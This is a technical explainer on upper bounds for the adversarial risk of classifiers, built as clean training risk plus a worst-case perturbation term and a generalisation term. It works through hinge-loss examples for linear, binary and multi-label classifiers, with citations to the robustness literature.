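# Bounding adversarial risk by clean training risk plus a worst-case perturbation term

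## Adversarial risk, clean risk and what the bound adds together

A classifier is a function that assigns labels to inputs, such as the names of objects to photographs. Its adversarial risk is its average loss when an attacker may change each input slightly before the classifier processes it. *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (Tu, Zhang and Tao, 2018) traces such attacks back to work on spam filters. Interest became widespread around 2014, after Szegedy and colleagues found that small changes to an image could make a neural network misclassify it.

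Nobody can compute the adversarial risk of most classifiers, because it depends on future inputs and on the worst of infinitely many possible changes to each one. Theorists instead bound it from above by adding the loss on the unaltered training data, the most an attack can increase that loss, and an allowance for how much higher the loss may be on new data.

### Examples, losses and perturbations

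An example $z=(x,y)$ pairs an input $x$, a list of $d$ numbers, with a label $y$. In binary classification, $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. In multi-label classification, $y$ is a list of $m$ such values. One dataset in *Attack Transferability Characterization for Adversarially Robust Multi-label Classification* (Yang, Han and Zhang, 2021) consists of phone apps with sixteen labels for different kinds of spying. For each label, a linear classifier has a weight vector $w$, computes the score $w\cdot x$ and predicts its sign. "Weights" will mean all the numbers learned in training, whether they form one vector or fill the layers of a neural network.

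A loss function turns a prediction into a number. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate. Because it jumps between these two values, it is awkward to minimise, and much of the theory uses a smoother substitute that is never smaller. The hinge loss, $\max\{0,\,1-y\,w\cdot x\}$, is zero only when the score $w\cdot x$ has the right sign and a size of at least 1. Otherwise, it grows linearly with the shortfall. For several labels, Yang and colleagues add up the hinge losses.

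The attacker knows the trained weights and adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the input $x$ without changing its true label. The perturbation must satisfy $\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$, where $\|\cdot\|$ is a norm (a measure of length) and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. The L2 norm is ordinary distance, so in two dimensions a budget of 0.1 allows any point in a disc of radius 0.1 around the input. With the same budget, the L∞ norm, which is the larger of $|\delta_1|$ and $|\delta_2|$, gives a square of side 0.2, and the L1 norm, $|\delta_1|+|\delta_2|$, gives a diamond with corners 0.1 from the input.

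Suppose $w=(3,4)$ and an example has $y=+1$. Inside the disc, the best attack pushes directly against $w$, with $\delta=(-0.06,-0.08)$, and lowers the score by 0.5. Inside the square, both coordinates can move the full 0.1 at once, which lowers the score by 0.7. Inside the diamond, the best attack puts the whole budget on the coordinate with the larger weight and lowers the score by 0.4. Dividing these amounts by the budget of 0.1 gives 5, 7 and 4, which are the L2, L1 and L∞ norms of $w$. Each is the dual of the norm that limits the attack, and it equals the largest change in a linear score per unit of budget. *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation* (Khim and Loh, 2019) uses the general rule that, for an attack limited in $L_p$, this largest change is the $L_q$ norm of the weights, where $1/p+1/q=1$.

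Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, argue that the dual norm distinguishes an attack from random noise. The attacker picks the signs so that the coordinates' effects add up, whereas the effects of noise mostly cancel out. They also warn that budgets in different norms are not comparable. Even in two dimensions, a corner of the square above lies outside the disc. In $d$ dimensions, a perturbation that moves every coordinate by $\varepsilon$ has L2 length $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. For a small colour image of 3,072 numbers, the matching L2 budget is therefore about 55 times the L∞ one, so a robustness figure means very little unless its norm is given.

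### Four risks, and weights that depend on chance

The clean loss of weights $w$ on example $z$ is $\ell(w,z)$, and the largest loss that any perturbation within the budget can produce is $\ell_\varepsilon(w,z)$. Each loss can be averaged over the $n$ training examples or over the distribution the examples come from, which gives four risks.

| | Empirical (training sample) | Population (new data) |
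|---|---|---|
| Clean | $\hat R(w)=\frac1n\sum_i \ell(w,z_i)$ | $R(w)=\mathbb E\,\ell(w,Z)$ |
| Adversarial | $\hat R_\varepsilon(w)=\frac1n\sum_i \ell_\varepsilon(w,z_i)$ | $R_\varepsilon(w)=\mathbb E\,\ell_\varepsilon(w,Z)$ |

Some papers call adversarial risk "robust" risk and clean risk "natural" or "standard" risk, but the quantities are the same. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) uses the same adversarial pair for language models, where the perturbation may shift the numerical representation of a text.

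The generalisation gap is population risk minus empirical risk, and it can be very large under attack. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, cite a deep image network trained on attacked images that correctly classified about 96% of attacked training images but only 47% of attacked test images. Under 0-1 loss, its adversarial risk was about 0.04 on the training images and 0.53 on the test images. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) describes the gap as still unaddressed in current training methods for language models.

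So far $w$ has been a fixed set of weights. In practice, a learning algorithm produces the weights from a random sample $S$, and a different sample would give different weights. Many algorithms also use random numbers, for instance to choose starting values or shuffle the examples. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, therefore describe an algorithm as a rule that assigns each sample a probability distribution $P_{W|S}$ and draws the learned weights $W$ from it. This description also covers deterministic algorithms, whose output still varies with the sample.

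The risk of the learned weights, $R_\varepsilon(W)$, is therefore itself random, as *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) points out for clean risk. Yang and colleagues define adversarial risk as the average of $R_\varepsilon(W)$ over training samples and the algorithm's own randomness. This average describes a training procedure and does not directly describe any single trained classifier. If the average adversarial error rate is 0.1, Markov's inequality implies that a training run has at most a one-in-five chance of ending with an error rate of 0.5 or more, which is a weak guarantee for anyone with a single run to deploy.

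### From an identity to a bound

The added loss of an example is $\Delta_\varepsilon(w,z)=\ell_\varepsilon(w,z)-\ell(w,z)$. It is never negative, because the attacker may choose $\delta=0$. Averaging over the training sample gives

$$\hat R_\varepsilon(w)=\hat R(w)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Delta_\varepsilon(w,z_i).$$

Adversarial empirical risk equals clean empirical risk plus the mean loss that the attack adds. This follows from the definition of added loss, so it holds for every loss, norm and classifier, including deep networks. Here are five invented training examples for $w=(3,4)$ under an L∞ budget of 0.1, which lets the attacker lower each signed score $y\,w\cdot x$ by up to 0.7.

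| Example | Signed score | Clean hinge loss | Hinge loss under attack | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 5 | −0.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Mean | | 0.48 | 1.04 | 0.56 |

With the 0-1 loss, the same attack raises the error rate from 0.2 to 0.6, because examples 3 and 4 change sign. Example 5 was already wrong, so it adds nothing. With this loss, the mean increase is the share of examples that the classifier gets right but that lie close enough to its decision boundary for the attacker to push them across. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) calls the population version of this share the boundary error, and splits robust error into natural error plus boundary error. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues use "adversarial damage" for the general case,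 the average increase in loss after an attack. They distinguish it from the probability that an attack changes the predicted class, because a change from one wrong class to another adds no 0-1 loss.

To reach new data, one adds the generalisation gap. Xu and Raginsky write expected population risk as expected empirical risk plus the expected gap, and their equation holds just as well with $\ell_\varepsilon$ in place of $\ell$. Combining it with the identity above gives

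$$\mathbb E\,R_\varepsilon(W)=\mathbb E\,\hat R(W)+\mathbb E\Big[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Delta_\varepsilon(W,Z_i)\Big]+\mathbb E\big[R_\varepsilon(W)-\hat R_\varepsilon(W)\big],$$

where $\mathbb E$ averages over samples and over the algorithm's randomness. This is still an equality. It is also of little use as it stands, because only the clean training risk is easy to measure (and even there, one training run gives one draw from the average).

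Computing the added loss requires finding the worst perturbation of every training example. For a linear score, the dual norm gives the worst case directly. For a deep network, the search is intractable in general, and real attacks find a damaging perturbation that may not be the worst. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) showed in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that a stronger attack reduced the accuracy of one ImageNet defence to 0%, from 75% in its original evaluation. Any attack gives a lower bound on the added loss, so adding its result to the clean training risk does not guarantee an upper bound on adversarial risk.

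The generalisation gap is out of reach for a plainer reason: nobody knows the distribution of the data. So the theory replaces both of these quantities by upper bounds. With a perturbation term $P_\varepsilon$ at least as large as the expected mean added loss, and a generalisation term $G_\varepsilon$ at least as large as the expected adversarial gap,

$$\mathbb E\,R_\varepsilon(W)\;\le\;\mathbb E\,\hat R(W)+P_\varepsilon+G_\varepsilon.$$

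All the slack in the bound comes from $P_\varepsilon$ and $G_\varepsilon$. In the table, the simplest choice of $P_\varepsilon$ adds the full 0.7, the budget times the dual norm, for every example. This bounds the adversarial training risk by $0.48+0.7=1.18$, while the true value is 1.04. The difference comes entirely from example 1, whose margin is large enough that the perturbation doesn't increase its loss.

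$G_\varepsilon$ cannot be taken from the ordinary theory of clean generalisation, which covers only the clean gap. The adversarial gap is the clean gap plus the difference between the average added loss on new data and on the training data. This difference cannot be ignored, because Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the gradients of the loss, which govern the added loss at small budgets, differed strikingly between training and test sets.

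When labels are noisy, a low adversarial training risk can also imply a large generalisation gap. For squared loss and a predictor whose output changes by at most $L$ times the distance its input moves, More, Das and colleagues (2026) show in *Does Order Matter* that the adversarial training risk is at most $(\sqrt{\hat R}+L\varepsilon)^2$, where $\hat R$ is the clean training risk. If the labels contain irreducible noise of variance $\sigma^2$, population risk cannot fall below $\sigma^2$, so the gap must be at least $\sigma^2-(\sqrt{\hat R}+L\varepsilon)^2$. Suppose $\sigma^2=0.25$, the clean training risk is 0.01 and $L\varepsilon=0.1$. Then the adversarial training risk is at most 0.04 and the gap is at least 0.21. A predictor that has memorised noisy labels can thus do very well on every measure computed from the training data while nearly all of its adversarial risk is in the generalisation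 gap.

### What an upper bound is good for

A valid upper bound holds for every attack within the budget, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Testing with known attacks cannot guarantee this. The bound's explicit formula also shows that a designer could lower it by reducing the training loss, the dual norm of the weights, or the dependence of the weights on the training sample.

A large bound is not evidence that a classifier is fragile, because the bound may be well above the true adversarial risk. For the same reason, a classifier with a smaller bound than another is not necessarily more robust. The guarantee also holds only under its assumptions. For example, a slight rotation of a photograph can fool a network, yet it may change many pixels by far more than a small L∞ budget allows. Because adversarial risk is an average over inputs, the bound also does not identify which inputs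 are at risk.

A bound is vacuous when it is at least as large as the largest value the risk can take. An error rate never exceeds 1, so a bound of 1.3 on it is true but uninformative. The same number can be vacuous for one risk and informative for another. The 1.18 from the table bounds the hinge loss of those five examples under attack, and it also bounds their error rate, because the hinge loss is never below the 0-1 loss. It is vacuous for the error rate, which is actually 0.6, but informative for the hinge loss, which could reach 6.7 under this attack if all inputs had length at most 1. An L2 budget of 0.1 would give $0.48+0.5=0.98$, which is barely informative about the error rate, even before adding any generalisation term.

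Some bounds can even become infinite. Tu and colleagues describe an earlier result, by Lee and Raginsky, that went to infinity as the attacker's budget shrank to zero, where the problem should become easy. Generalisation terms based on the mutual information between sample and weights, which measures how much the weights reveal about the data, can also be infinite. *A unified framework for information-theoretic generalization bounds* (2023) notes that this happens, for instance, when a deterministic algorithm learns from continuous data and its weights also vary continuously.

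### Where the form comes from

Bounds of this form first appeared for single-label classifiers, in concurrent work by Khim and Loh, Yin and colleagues, and Tu and colleagues. For linear classifiers, Khim and Loh take the clean hinge loss and add the product of the budget, the dual norm and the share of training examples whose hinge loss is positive under attack. In the table, that share is 0.8 and the budget times the dual norm is 0.7, so the product is 0.56, which equals the mean added loss. In general, the product can exceed the mean added loss. Tu and colleagues add the budget times a constant that limits how fast the loss can rise as the input moves. Yin and colleagues focus on the gap between training and population risk. All three papers' results hold with high probability for every classifier in a class at once, so they do not average over training runs.

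Yang, Han and Zhang (2020), in *Characterizing the Evasion Attackability of Multi-label Classifiers*, extended the idea to multiple labels. For a linear classifier, they bounded the worst-case training loss by the clean training loss plus the perturbation budget times a constant. The constant is the largest factor by which the weight matrix can stretch an input, or 1 if that is larger. Their generalisation term still measured the richness of a whole class of classifiers. In 2021, they argued that this analysis could not capture how one perturbation carries over from label to label. The perturbation term in their new theorem includes a constant that depends on how the labels' weight vectors align. The generalisation term uses conditional mutual information, which measures how well the learned weights reveal which example from each candidate pair the algorithm trained on. They prove the theorem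 for linear classifiers with hinge loss and assert, without proof, that the conclusion extends to feed-forward networks.

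## How much loss an attack can add to one prediction

For a linear binary classifier with hinge loss, the added loss has an exact formula, so one can check how much the budget times the dual norm overstates it for each example.

### The worst case for a linear score

Write $m=y\,w\cdot x$ for an example's signed score, also called its margin, which is positive when the prediction is correct. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the margin to $m+y\,w\cdot\delta$. Since the dual norm $\|w\|_*$ is the largest change in score per unit of budget, an attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ can lower the margin by $r=\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ and no further. The label makes no difference, because the attacker may use $-\delta$ whenever $\delta$ is allowed. Call $r$ the reach of the attack. The hinge loss never falls as the margin shrinks, so the lowest margin gives the largest loss:

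$$\ell_\varepsilon(w,z)=\max\{0,\;1-m+r\}.$$

Khim and Loh prove this in two steps. The first shows that, for any loss that only falls as the margin rises, the largest loss an attack can cause is the loss at the lowest margin it can reach. This holds whether or not the classifier is linear. The second step uses linearity to compute that lowest margin. A constant offset in the score doesn't affect how far the attacker can lower the margin, because the attacker cannot change the offset.

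The same argument covers the logistic loss, $\ln(1+e^{-m})$. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) writes this loss under an L∞ attack as $\ln(1+e^{-m+r})$, where $r$ is the budget times the L1 norm of the weights. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2024) sets up the problem for any smooth convex loss that does not increase with the margin, such as the squared hinge loss.

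The formula assumes that the attacker can use every perturbation within the budget. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, also require the perturbed input to stay in its valid range. A pixel at full brightness cannot become brighter, so some perturbations within the budget may be unavailable to an attack on an image, and the formula then gives an upper bound. The formula is exact for the last layer of a network if the attacker perturbs that layer's input directly. Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, train against such perturbations. Their reformulation equals the worst case for binary hinge and logistic loss, but only bounds it from above for cross-entropy (the usual loss for choosing among several classes).

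### Three ranges of margin

Subtracting the clean hinge loss gives the added loss:

$$\Delta_\varepsilon(w,z)=\begin{cases} r & \text{if } m\le 1,\\ 1+r-m & \text{if } 1<m<1+r,\\ 0 & \text{if } m\ge 1+r.\end{cases}$$

When the margin $m$ is at most 1, each unit of margin the attack removes adds one unit of hinge loss. When $m$ is between 1 and $1+r$, the attack must lower the margin by $m-1$ before the loss starts to rise. When $m$ is above $1+r$, the attack cannot lower the margin to 1, so it adds no loss.

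The usual upper bound adds $r$ for every example, regardless of which range its margin falls in. This amount grows in proportion to the budget, and the bound is exact only for margins of at most 1. With a single label, the perturbation term of Yang and colleagues works the same way, since it equals the budget times the L2 norm of $w$ whatever the example's margin. They acknowledge the limitation when discussing training methods, noting that whether an attack succeeds within a given budget also depends on the margin.

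Take $w=(3,4)$ and an L2 budget of 0.1, so that $r=0.5$, and three training examples with one margin in each range.

| Margin | Clean hinge loss | Hinge loss under attack | Added loss | Linear charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 0.2 | 0.467 | 0.267 | 0.5 |

The bound is $0.2+0.5=0.7$, and the true value is 0.467. Most of the difference comes from the third example, whose loss the attack cannot increase.

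Khim and Loh's bound adds the perturbation penalty only for examples with a positive hinge loss under attack. Two of the three examples here have one, so the bound is $0.2+0.333=0.533$. The rest of the excess comes from the second example, whose surplus the bound ignores. Khim and Loh remark that their extra term vanishes if the classifier gets the perturbed examples right, but it must get them right with a margin of at least 1. An example that the attack pushes down to a margin of 0.7 still has a positive hinge loss, so the bound adds the full penalty for it.

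With the logistic loss, the linear perturbation term always overstates the loss an attack adds, because the loss rises by less than one unit for each unit of lost margin, however badly the classifier does on the example. For the same three examples, the attack adds 0.231, 0.140 and 0.030, an average of 0.134, which is roughly a quarter of the linear term.

The scale of the weights also affects the hinge loss. Doubling $w$ doubles every score and the reach, while the loss's threshold stays at 1. The doubling doesn't change any prediction or any example's distance from the decision boundary (the set of inputs with score zero).

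| Weights | Clean hinge loss | Hinge loss under attack | Clean loss plus linear charge | Error rate under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 2) | 0.4 | 0.567 | 0.65 | 1/3 |
| (3, 4) | 0.2 | 0.467 | 0.7 | 1/3 |
| (6, 8) | 0.067 | 0.4 | 1.067 | 1/3 |

All three rows describe the same classifier. From the second row to the third, the true adversarial hinge loss falls while the bound rises above 1, too high to constrain the error rate. A difference in this bound between two classifiers may therefore reflect only the size of their weights.

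### The attack norm and the number of inputs

Switching from the L2 budget to an L∞ budget of the same size raises the dual norm of $(3,4)$ from 5 to 7 and the reach from 0.5 to 0.7. The three losses under attack become 1.3, 0.5 and 0. Their mean is 0.6, and the bound on it is 0.9. An L1 budget of 0.1 has a reach of 0.4, which gives a mean of 0.4 and a bound of 0.6.

These differences are modest in two dimensions, but they grow with the number of inputs. With $d$ inputs, the L1 norm of a weight vector can be between 1 and $\sqrt d$ times its L2 norm. Consider a linear classifier for colour images of 3,072 numbers, with weights of L2 norm 1, under an L∞ budget of 8/255 (about 0.031, a common choice when pixel values run from 0 to 1). If only one weight is nonzero, an attack can change the score by at most 0.031. If all the weights have equal magnitude, the L1 norm is about 55 and an attack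 can change the score by up to 1.74. The linear perturbation term alone is then large enough to make the bound on the error rate vacuous.

Yin and colleagues find the same dependence in the generalisation term. If the weights have $L_p$ norm at most $W$, the L1 norm can be as large as $W d^{1/q}$, where $1/p+1/q=1$. The factor $d^{1/q}$ also appears in their measure of how rich the class of classifiers is under an L∞ attack. They prove that this factor is unavoidable for every $p>1$. It disappears for $p=1$ because the constraint then limits the L1 norm directly.

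This growth is partly due to units, since budgets in different norms are not comparable. In the two-dimensional example, a disc would need a radius of 0.141 to contain the whole square of L∞ perturbations. An L2 attack with that budget has a reach of 0.707, slightly more than the L∞ attack's 0.7. More inputs can also raise the margin. If every input number had size 0.5 and pushed the score towards the correct label, the margin would be 0.5 times the L1 norm of the weights, and an L∞ attack with a budget of 0.031 could remove about 6% of it in any dimension. High dimension is harmful when the clean score depends on a few inputs, or on contributions that largely cancel, while the attacker can use all of the weights at once.

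### Error rates and the distance to the boundary

No constant times the perturbation size can bound the increase in 0-1 loss, because an arbitrarily small perturbation can raise the loss from 0 to 1. Whether an attack can flip a correct prediction depends on the example's distance from the decision boundary. For a linear classifier, this distance, measured in the attack's norm, is the absolute value of the score divided by the dual norm of the weight vector. The example with margin 0.4 is 0.08 from the boundary in L2 distance and 0.057 in L∞ distance. A budget of 0.1 in either norm is enough to flip this example but not the other two. Both attacks therefore raise the error rate from 0 to 1/3, although they produce different hinge losses.

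For any binary classifier that predicts by the sign of a score, the split into natural and boundary error from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* reads

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f)=R_{\text{nat}}(f)+R_{\text{bdy}}(f).$$

Here $f$ is the score function, $R_{\text{rob}}$ is the adversarial error rate, $R_{\text{nat}}$ is the clean error rate, and $R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share of inputs that are correctly classified but lie within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary.

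A toy example in the paper shows how much natural error and boundary error can differ. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true label alternates from one interval of length $\varepsilon$ to the next. A classifier that follows the labels perfectly has no natural error, but every input is within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary, so its boundary error is 1. A classifier that always predicts "positive" has no boundary, so it is wrong on half the inputs with or without an attack. It is therefore more robust than the first classifier, which an attack can make wrong on every input.

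Later papers refine the split. *Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees* (2024) measures the distance to the boundary in units of score, by multiplying the budget by a Lipschitz constant (a limit on how fast the score can change). For a linear classifier, this product is the reach $r$. *Robust Alignment* (2026) defines separate risks for misclassified examples, correctly classified examples that a perturbation flips, and those it does not flip. In the linear case, these three groups have margins of at most 0, between 0 and $r$, and above $r$, respectively.

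The boundary error at a given budget is the fraction of examples that are classified correctly but lie within that distance of the boundary. Yadav and colleagues estimated these distances for 388 clothing images from the FashionMNIST test set that every model in the comparison classified correctly. For each image, they searched for the smallest L∞ perturbation with which a strong attack succeeded. These are upper estimates, because an attack can miss the smallest damaging perturbation. On the median image, kernel logistic regression (which scores an input by its similarity to the training examples) withstood larger perturbations than two neural networks trained against attacks with a budget of 8/255, even though it had no such training. In some of their experiments, kernel methods were 40 percentage points more accurate under attack than ordinarily trained networks with nearly the same clean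 accuracy, so natural error is evidently a poor guide to boundary error.

### A smooth upper bound on the boundary error

To make the split usable in training, *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* bounds both of its parts with a smoother loss $\phi$. With the hinge loss, $\phi(m)=\max\{0,1-m\}$, the upper bound reads

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f)-R_{\text{nat}}^*\;\le\;R_\phi(f)-R_\phi^*+\mathbb E\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\phi\!\left(\frac{f(X)\,f(X+\delta)}{\lambda}\right).$$

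$R_\phi$ is the clean hinge risk, the starred terms are the lowest values any classifier could achieve, and $\lambda$ is any positive number. For other losses, a known function converts the difference $R_\phi-R_\phi^*$ into a bound on excess clean error. The last term bounds the boundary error because, if a perturbation takes the input across the boundary, the two scores have opposite signs, their product is negative, and $\phi$ is at least 1. TRADES, the training method built on the bound, minimises the clean loss plus this last term, which does not include the true label.

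The bound can be loose for two reasons. First, the last term also counts misclassified inputs near the boundary, which the natural error has already counted. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020), which derives its own upper bound from the same split, attributes one of its inequalities to such inputs. Second, the term can be positive even when no perturbation crosses the boundary, by an amount that depends on $\lambda$. If the three examples above are the whole population and the weights are multiplied by 2.5, the clean hinge loss is zero. With $\lambda=5.25$, the bound is then 0.349, close to the true error rate of 0.333, while the exact adversarial hinge loss is 0.417 and the linear charge is 1.25. As $\lambda$ grows, the last term approaches 1 for every example, so the bound becomes useless.

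The paper proves a matching lower bound for losses that approach zero as the margin grows. For any target value of the left-hand side, there is a distribution, a score function and a $\lambda$ that bring the two sides of the bound arbitrarily close. No better formula of the same kind can therefore hold for all distributions, but the bound may still be loose on a particular dataset.

The authors also measured the difference between the two sides of the bound, using a small network that distinguished handwritten 1s from 3s. The difference was between 0.0059 and 0.0068, which they call very small. But the adversarial error rate was only between 0.0057 and 0.0066, and the clean optimum was zero, so the bound was about twice the quantity it bounds. The true difference may be larger, because they used an attack to approximate the maximum in the last term.

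The theorem covers two classes. For more classes, TRADES uses a heuristic extension that compares the network's outputs on clean and perturbed inputs by their Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. *THAT* (2021) points out that this divergence sums over all classes, so the many classes with tiny probabilities dominate it. Those classes don't matter in practice, so a large divergence is then a poor indicator of whether an attack can change the prediction.

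Zhong (2025) proves in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* that no useful guarantee holds for all distributions that minimising the adversarial hinge loss also minimises the adversarial error rate. For linear classifiers and simple networks, even a classifier with the lowest possible adversarial hinge risk is not guaranteed to have an adversarial error rate less than 0.5 above the best in its class. The result extends to every convex loss that takes the worst case over perturbations. The adversarial hinge loss is still a valid upper bound on the adversarial error rate, but the classifier with the smallest bound may be far from the most robust one.

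The guarantees become useful again if one label is clearly more likely than the other at every input. In a simulation by Zhong, the adversarial hinge risk and the adversarial error rate are nearly equal. Seven eighths of the examples lie just close enough to the decision boundary for the attack to push their scores slightly below zero, where the hinge loss is barely above 1. The rest have margins so large that the hinge loss and the classification error both stay at zero.

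### When the linear charge is tight

For one example with hinge loss, the linear charge exceeds the true added loss by

$$r-\Delta_\varepsilon(w,z)=\min\{r,\;\max\{0,\,m-1\}\},$$

that is, by the surplus margin above 1 or by the reach, whichever is smaller. To average over a training sample, let $F(u)$ be the share of examples with margin at most $u$. As the reach grows from 0 to $r$, the loss of an example starts to rise once the reach exceeds its surplus. At reach $t$, the mean loss is therefore growing at a rate equal to the share of examples with margins below $1+t$. Adding up this growth gives

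$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Delta_\varepsilon(w,z_i)=\int_0^r F(1+t)\,dt,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r\,F(1)\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Delta_\varepsilon(w,z_i)\;\le\;r\,F(1+r).$$

The linear perturbation term replaces $F$ with 1 throughout. For the three examples under the L2 attack, the inequalities bound the mean added loss between 0.167 and 0.333, and the true value is 0.267.

The linear perturbation term is tight when nearly all training margins are at most 1, as when classes overlap, labels are noisy or a penalty keeps the weights small. It is loose when many examples have margins well above 1. Khim and Loh likewise call it loose wherever a good robust linear classifier exists. The term tends to overstate the added loss more as the classifier fits its training data better. For example, a clean hinge loss of zero requires every margin to be at least 1, and the term is then exact only if every margin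 equals 1.

A smaller budget doesn't fix this. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the excess goes to zero, but the ratio of true added loss to linear charge tends to $F(1)$, so in the three-example case the charge ends up three times too large. With a very large budget the ratio approaches 1, because the excess cannot exceed the mean surplus margin. By then the bound on the error rate is vacuous, since a reach of 1 is enough to make it so.

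The bound on the error rate can be loose even when the charge is exact, because the error rate depends on margins between 0 and $r$, not on those near 1. Suppose every margin is 0.6 and the reach is 0.5. The attack flips nothing, so the adversarial error rate is zero, but the linear charge, which is exact here, gives a bound of $0.4+0.5=0.9$. Multiplying the weights by 10 raises the margins to 6 and the reach to 5. The exact adversarial hinge loss then drops to zero, which proves that no training example can be flipped. With the linear charge, the best rescaling lowers the bound only to $0.5/0.6=0.83$, the budget divided by the distance to the boundary. On such a sample, the linear charge therefore guarantees an error rate of at most 0.1 only if every example is at least ten budgets from the boundary, while the exact formula guarantees zero errors once the distance exceeds one budget.

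## One attack on several labels at once

A multi-label classifier has one weight vector per label, but an attacker must use the same perturbation of the input against all the labels. The perturbation that most harms one label may do little to another, or may even correct it. Adding up the labels' separate worst cases can therefore overstate the loss an attack adds. Yang and colleagues' theorem instead uses a constant that bounds the total harm from a single perturbation.

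### The largest total loss

Let there be $m$ labels with weight vectors $w_1,\dots,w_m$, the rows of a matrix $W$. For an example with labels $y_1,\dots,y_m$, call $v_j=y_jw_j$ the signed weight vector of label $j$. It points in the direction that makes the prediction for label $j$ more securely correct. The margin of the label is $u_j=v_j\cdot x$, and the multi-label hinge loss is

$$\ell(W,z)=\sum_{j=1}^m\max\{0,\,1-u_j\}.$$

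A perturbation $\delta$ changes the margin of label $j$ by $v_j\cdot\delta$. The label's hinge loss cannot rise when the margin grows, and when the margin shrinks, the loss rises by at most the size of the decrease, $-v_j\cdot\delta$. The total loss therefore rises by at most $\sum_j\max\{0,-v_j\cdot\delta\}$.

Now give each label a switch $b_j$ that is either 0 or 1. The sum just found equals the largest value of $-\big(\sum_j b_jv_j\big)\cdot\delta$ over all settings of the switches, since the best setting turns on exactly the labels that $\delta$ harms. It remains to choose the worst $\delta$. Two maximisations can be done in either order, so fix the switches first. The chosen signed vectors then add up to one vector, and the attack on it is the same linear problem as for a single label. Its answer is the budget times the dual norm of the sum. Hence

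$$\Delta_\varepsilon(W,z)\le\varepsilon\,C,\qquad C=\max_{b\in\{0,1\}^m}\Big\|\sum_{j=1}^m b_j\,y_j\,w_j\Big\|_*.$$

$C$ is the joint sensitivity constant. Yang and colleagues define it for L2 attacks, where the dual norm is ordinary length. Their proof arrives at the same maximum but is longer. It sorts perturbations by the labels they harm and shows by contradiction that the best direction for the best subset harms every label in that subset. With a single label, $C$ is the dual norm of $w$. With several, $C$ depends on the example only through its labels, so two inputs with the same labels have the same $C$ even if their margins differ.

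### When an attack adds the full amount

The switches also give an exact formula for the loss under attack:

$$\ell_\varepsilon(W,z)=\max_{b\in\{0,1\}^m}\Big[\sum_j b_j(1-u_j)+\varepsilon\Big\|\sum_j b_jv_j\Big\|_*\Big].$$

The clean loss is the maximum of the first sum alone, and $\varepsilon C$ is the maximum of the second part alone. The attack adds the full $\varepsilon C$ only if one subset of labels maximizes both. Every label in that subset must have a margin of at most 1, so that its hinge loss rises immediately. Every label outside it must have a margin of at least 1, because otherwise the perturbation may reduce that label's loss and offset some of the increase.

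The table shows five cases with two labels, signed weight vectors of length 1 and an L2 budget of 0.1.

| Signed weight vectors | Margins | Clean loss | Loss under attack | Added loss | $\varepsilon C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Orthogonal | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.141 | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| Orthogonal | 0.5 and 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.141 |
| Opposed | 3 and −3 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
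| Opposed | 0.5 and −0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.1 |

In the third row, the attacker can't raise the loss on the label with margin 3, so it does best to ignore that label. In the last row, any perturbation that raises the loss on one label by 0.1 lowers the loss on the other by 0.1. This offset can't occur with a single label, where a margin of at most 1 is enough to make the linear charge exact.

### Aligned, orthogonal and opposed labels

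For two weight vectors of length 1, let $\theta$ be the angle between the signed vectors. Their sum has length $\sqrt{2+2\cos\theta}$, and the attacker can always concentrate on one label, so $C=\max\{1,\sqrt{2+2\cos\theta}\}$. If both labels have the same sign, $C$ is 2 for aligned weight vectors, $\sqrt2$ for orthogonal ones and 1 for opposed ones. If the labels have different signs, one vector flips, so the values for aligned and opposed weight vectors swap.

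The average of $C$ over a dataset therefore depends on how often the labels agree as well as on the weights. Suppose each label is positive half the time, independently of the other. Aligned weights then give $C=2$ on half the examples and $C=1$ on the rest, an average of 1.5. Orthogonal weights give $C=1.414$ on every example, which is only 6% lower. The average does not rise steadily as the weights go from orthogonal to aligned. At an angle of 60° between the weight vectors it is 1.366, lower than for orthogonal weights.

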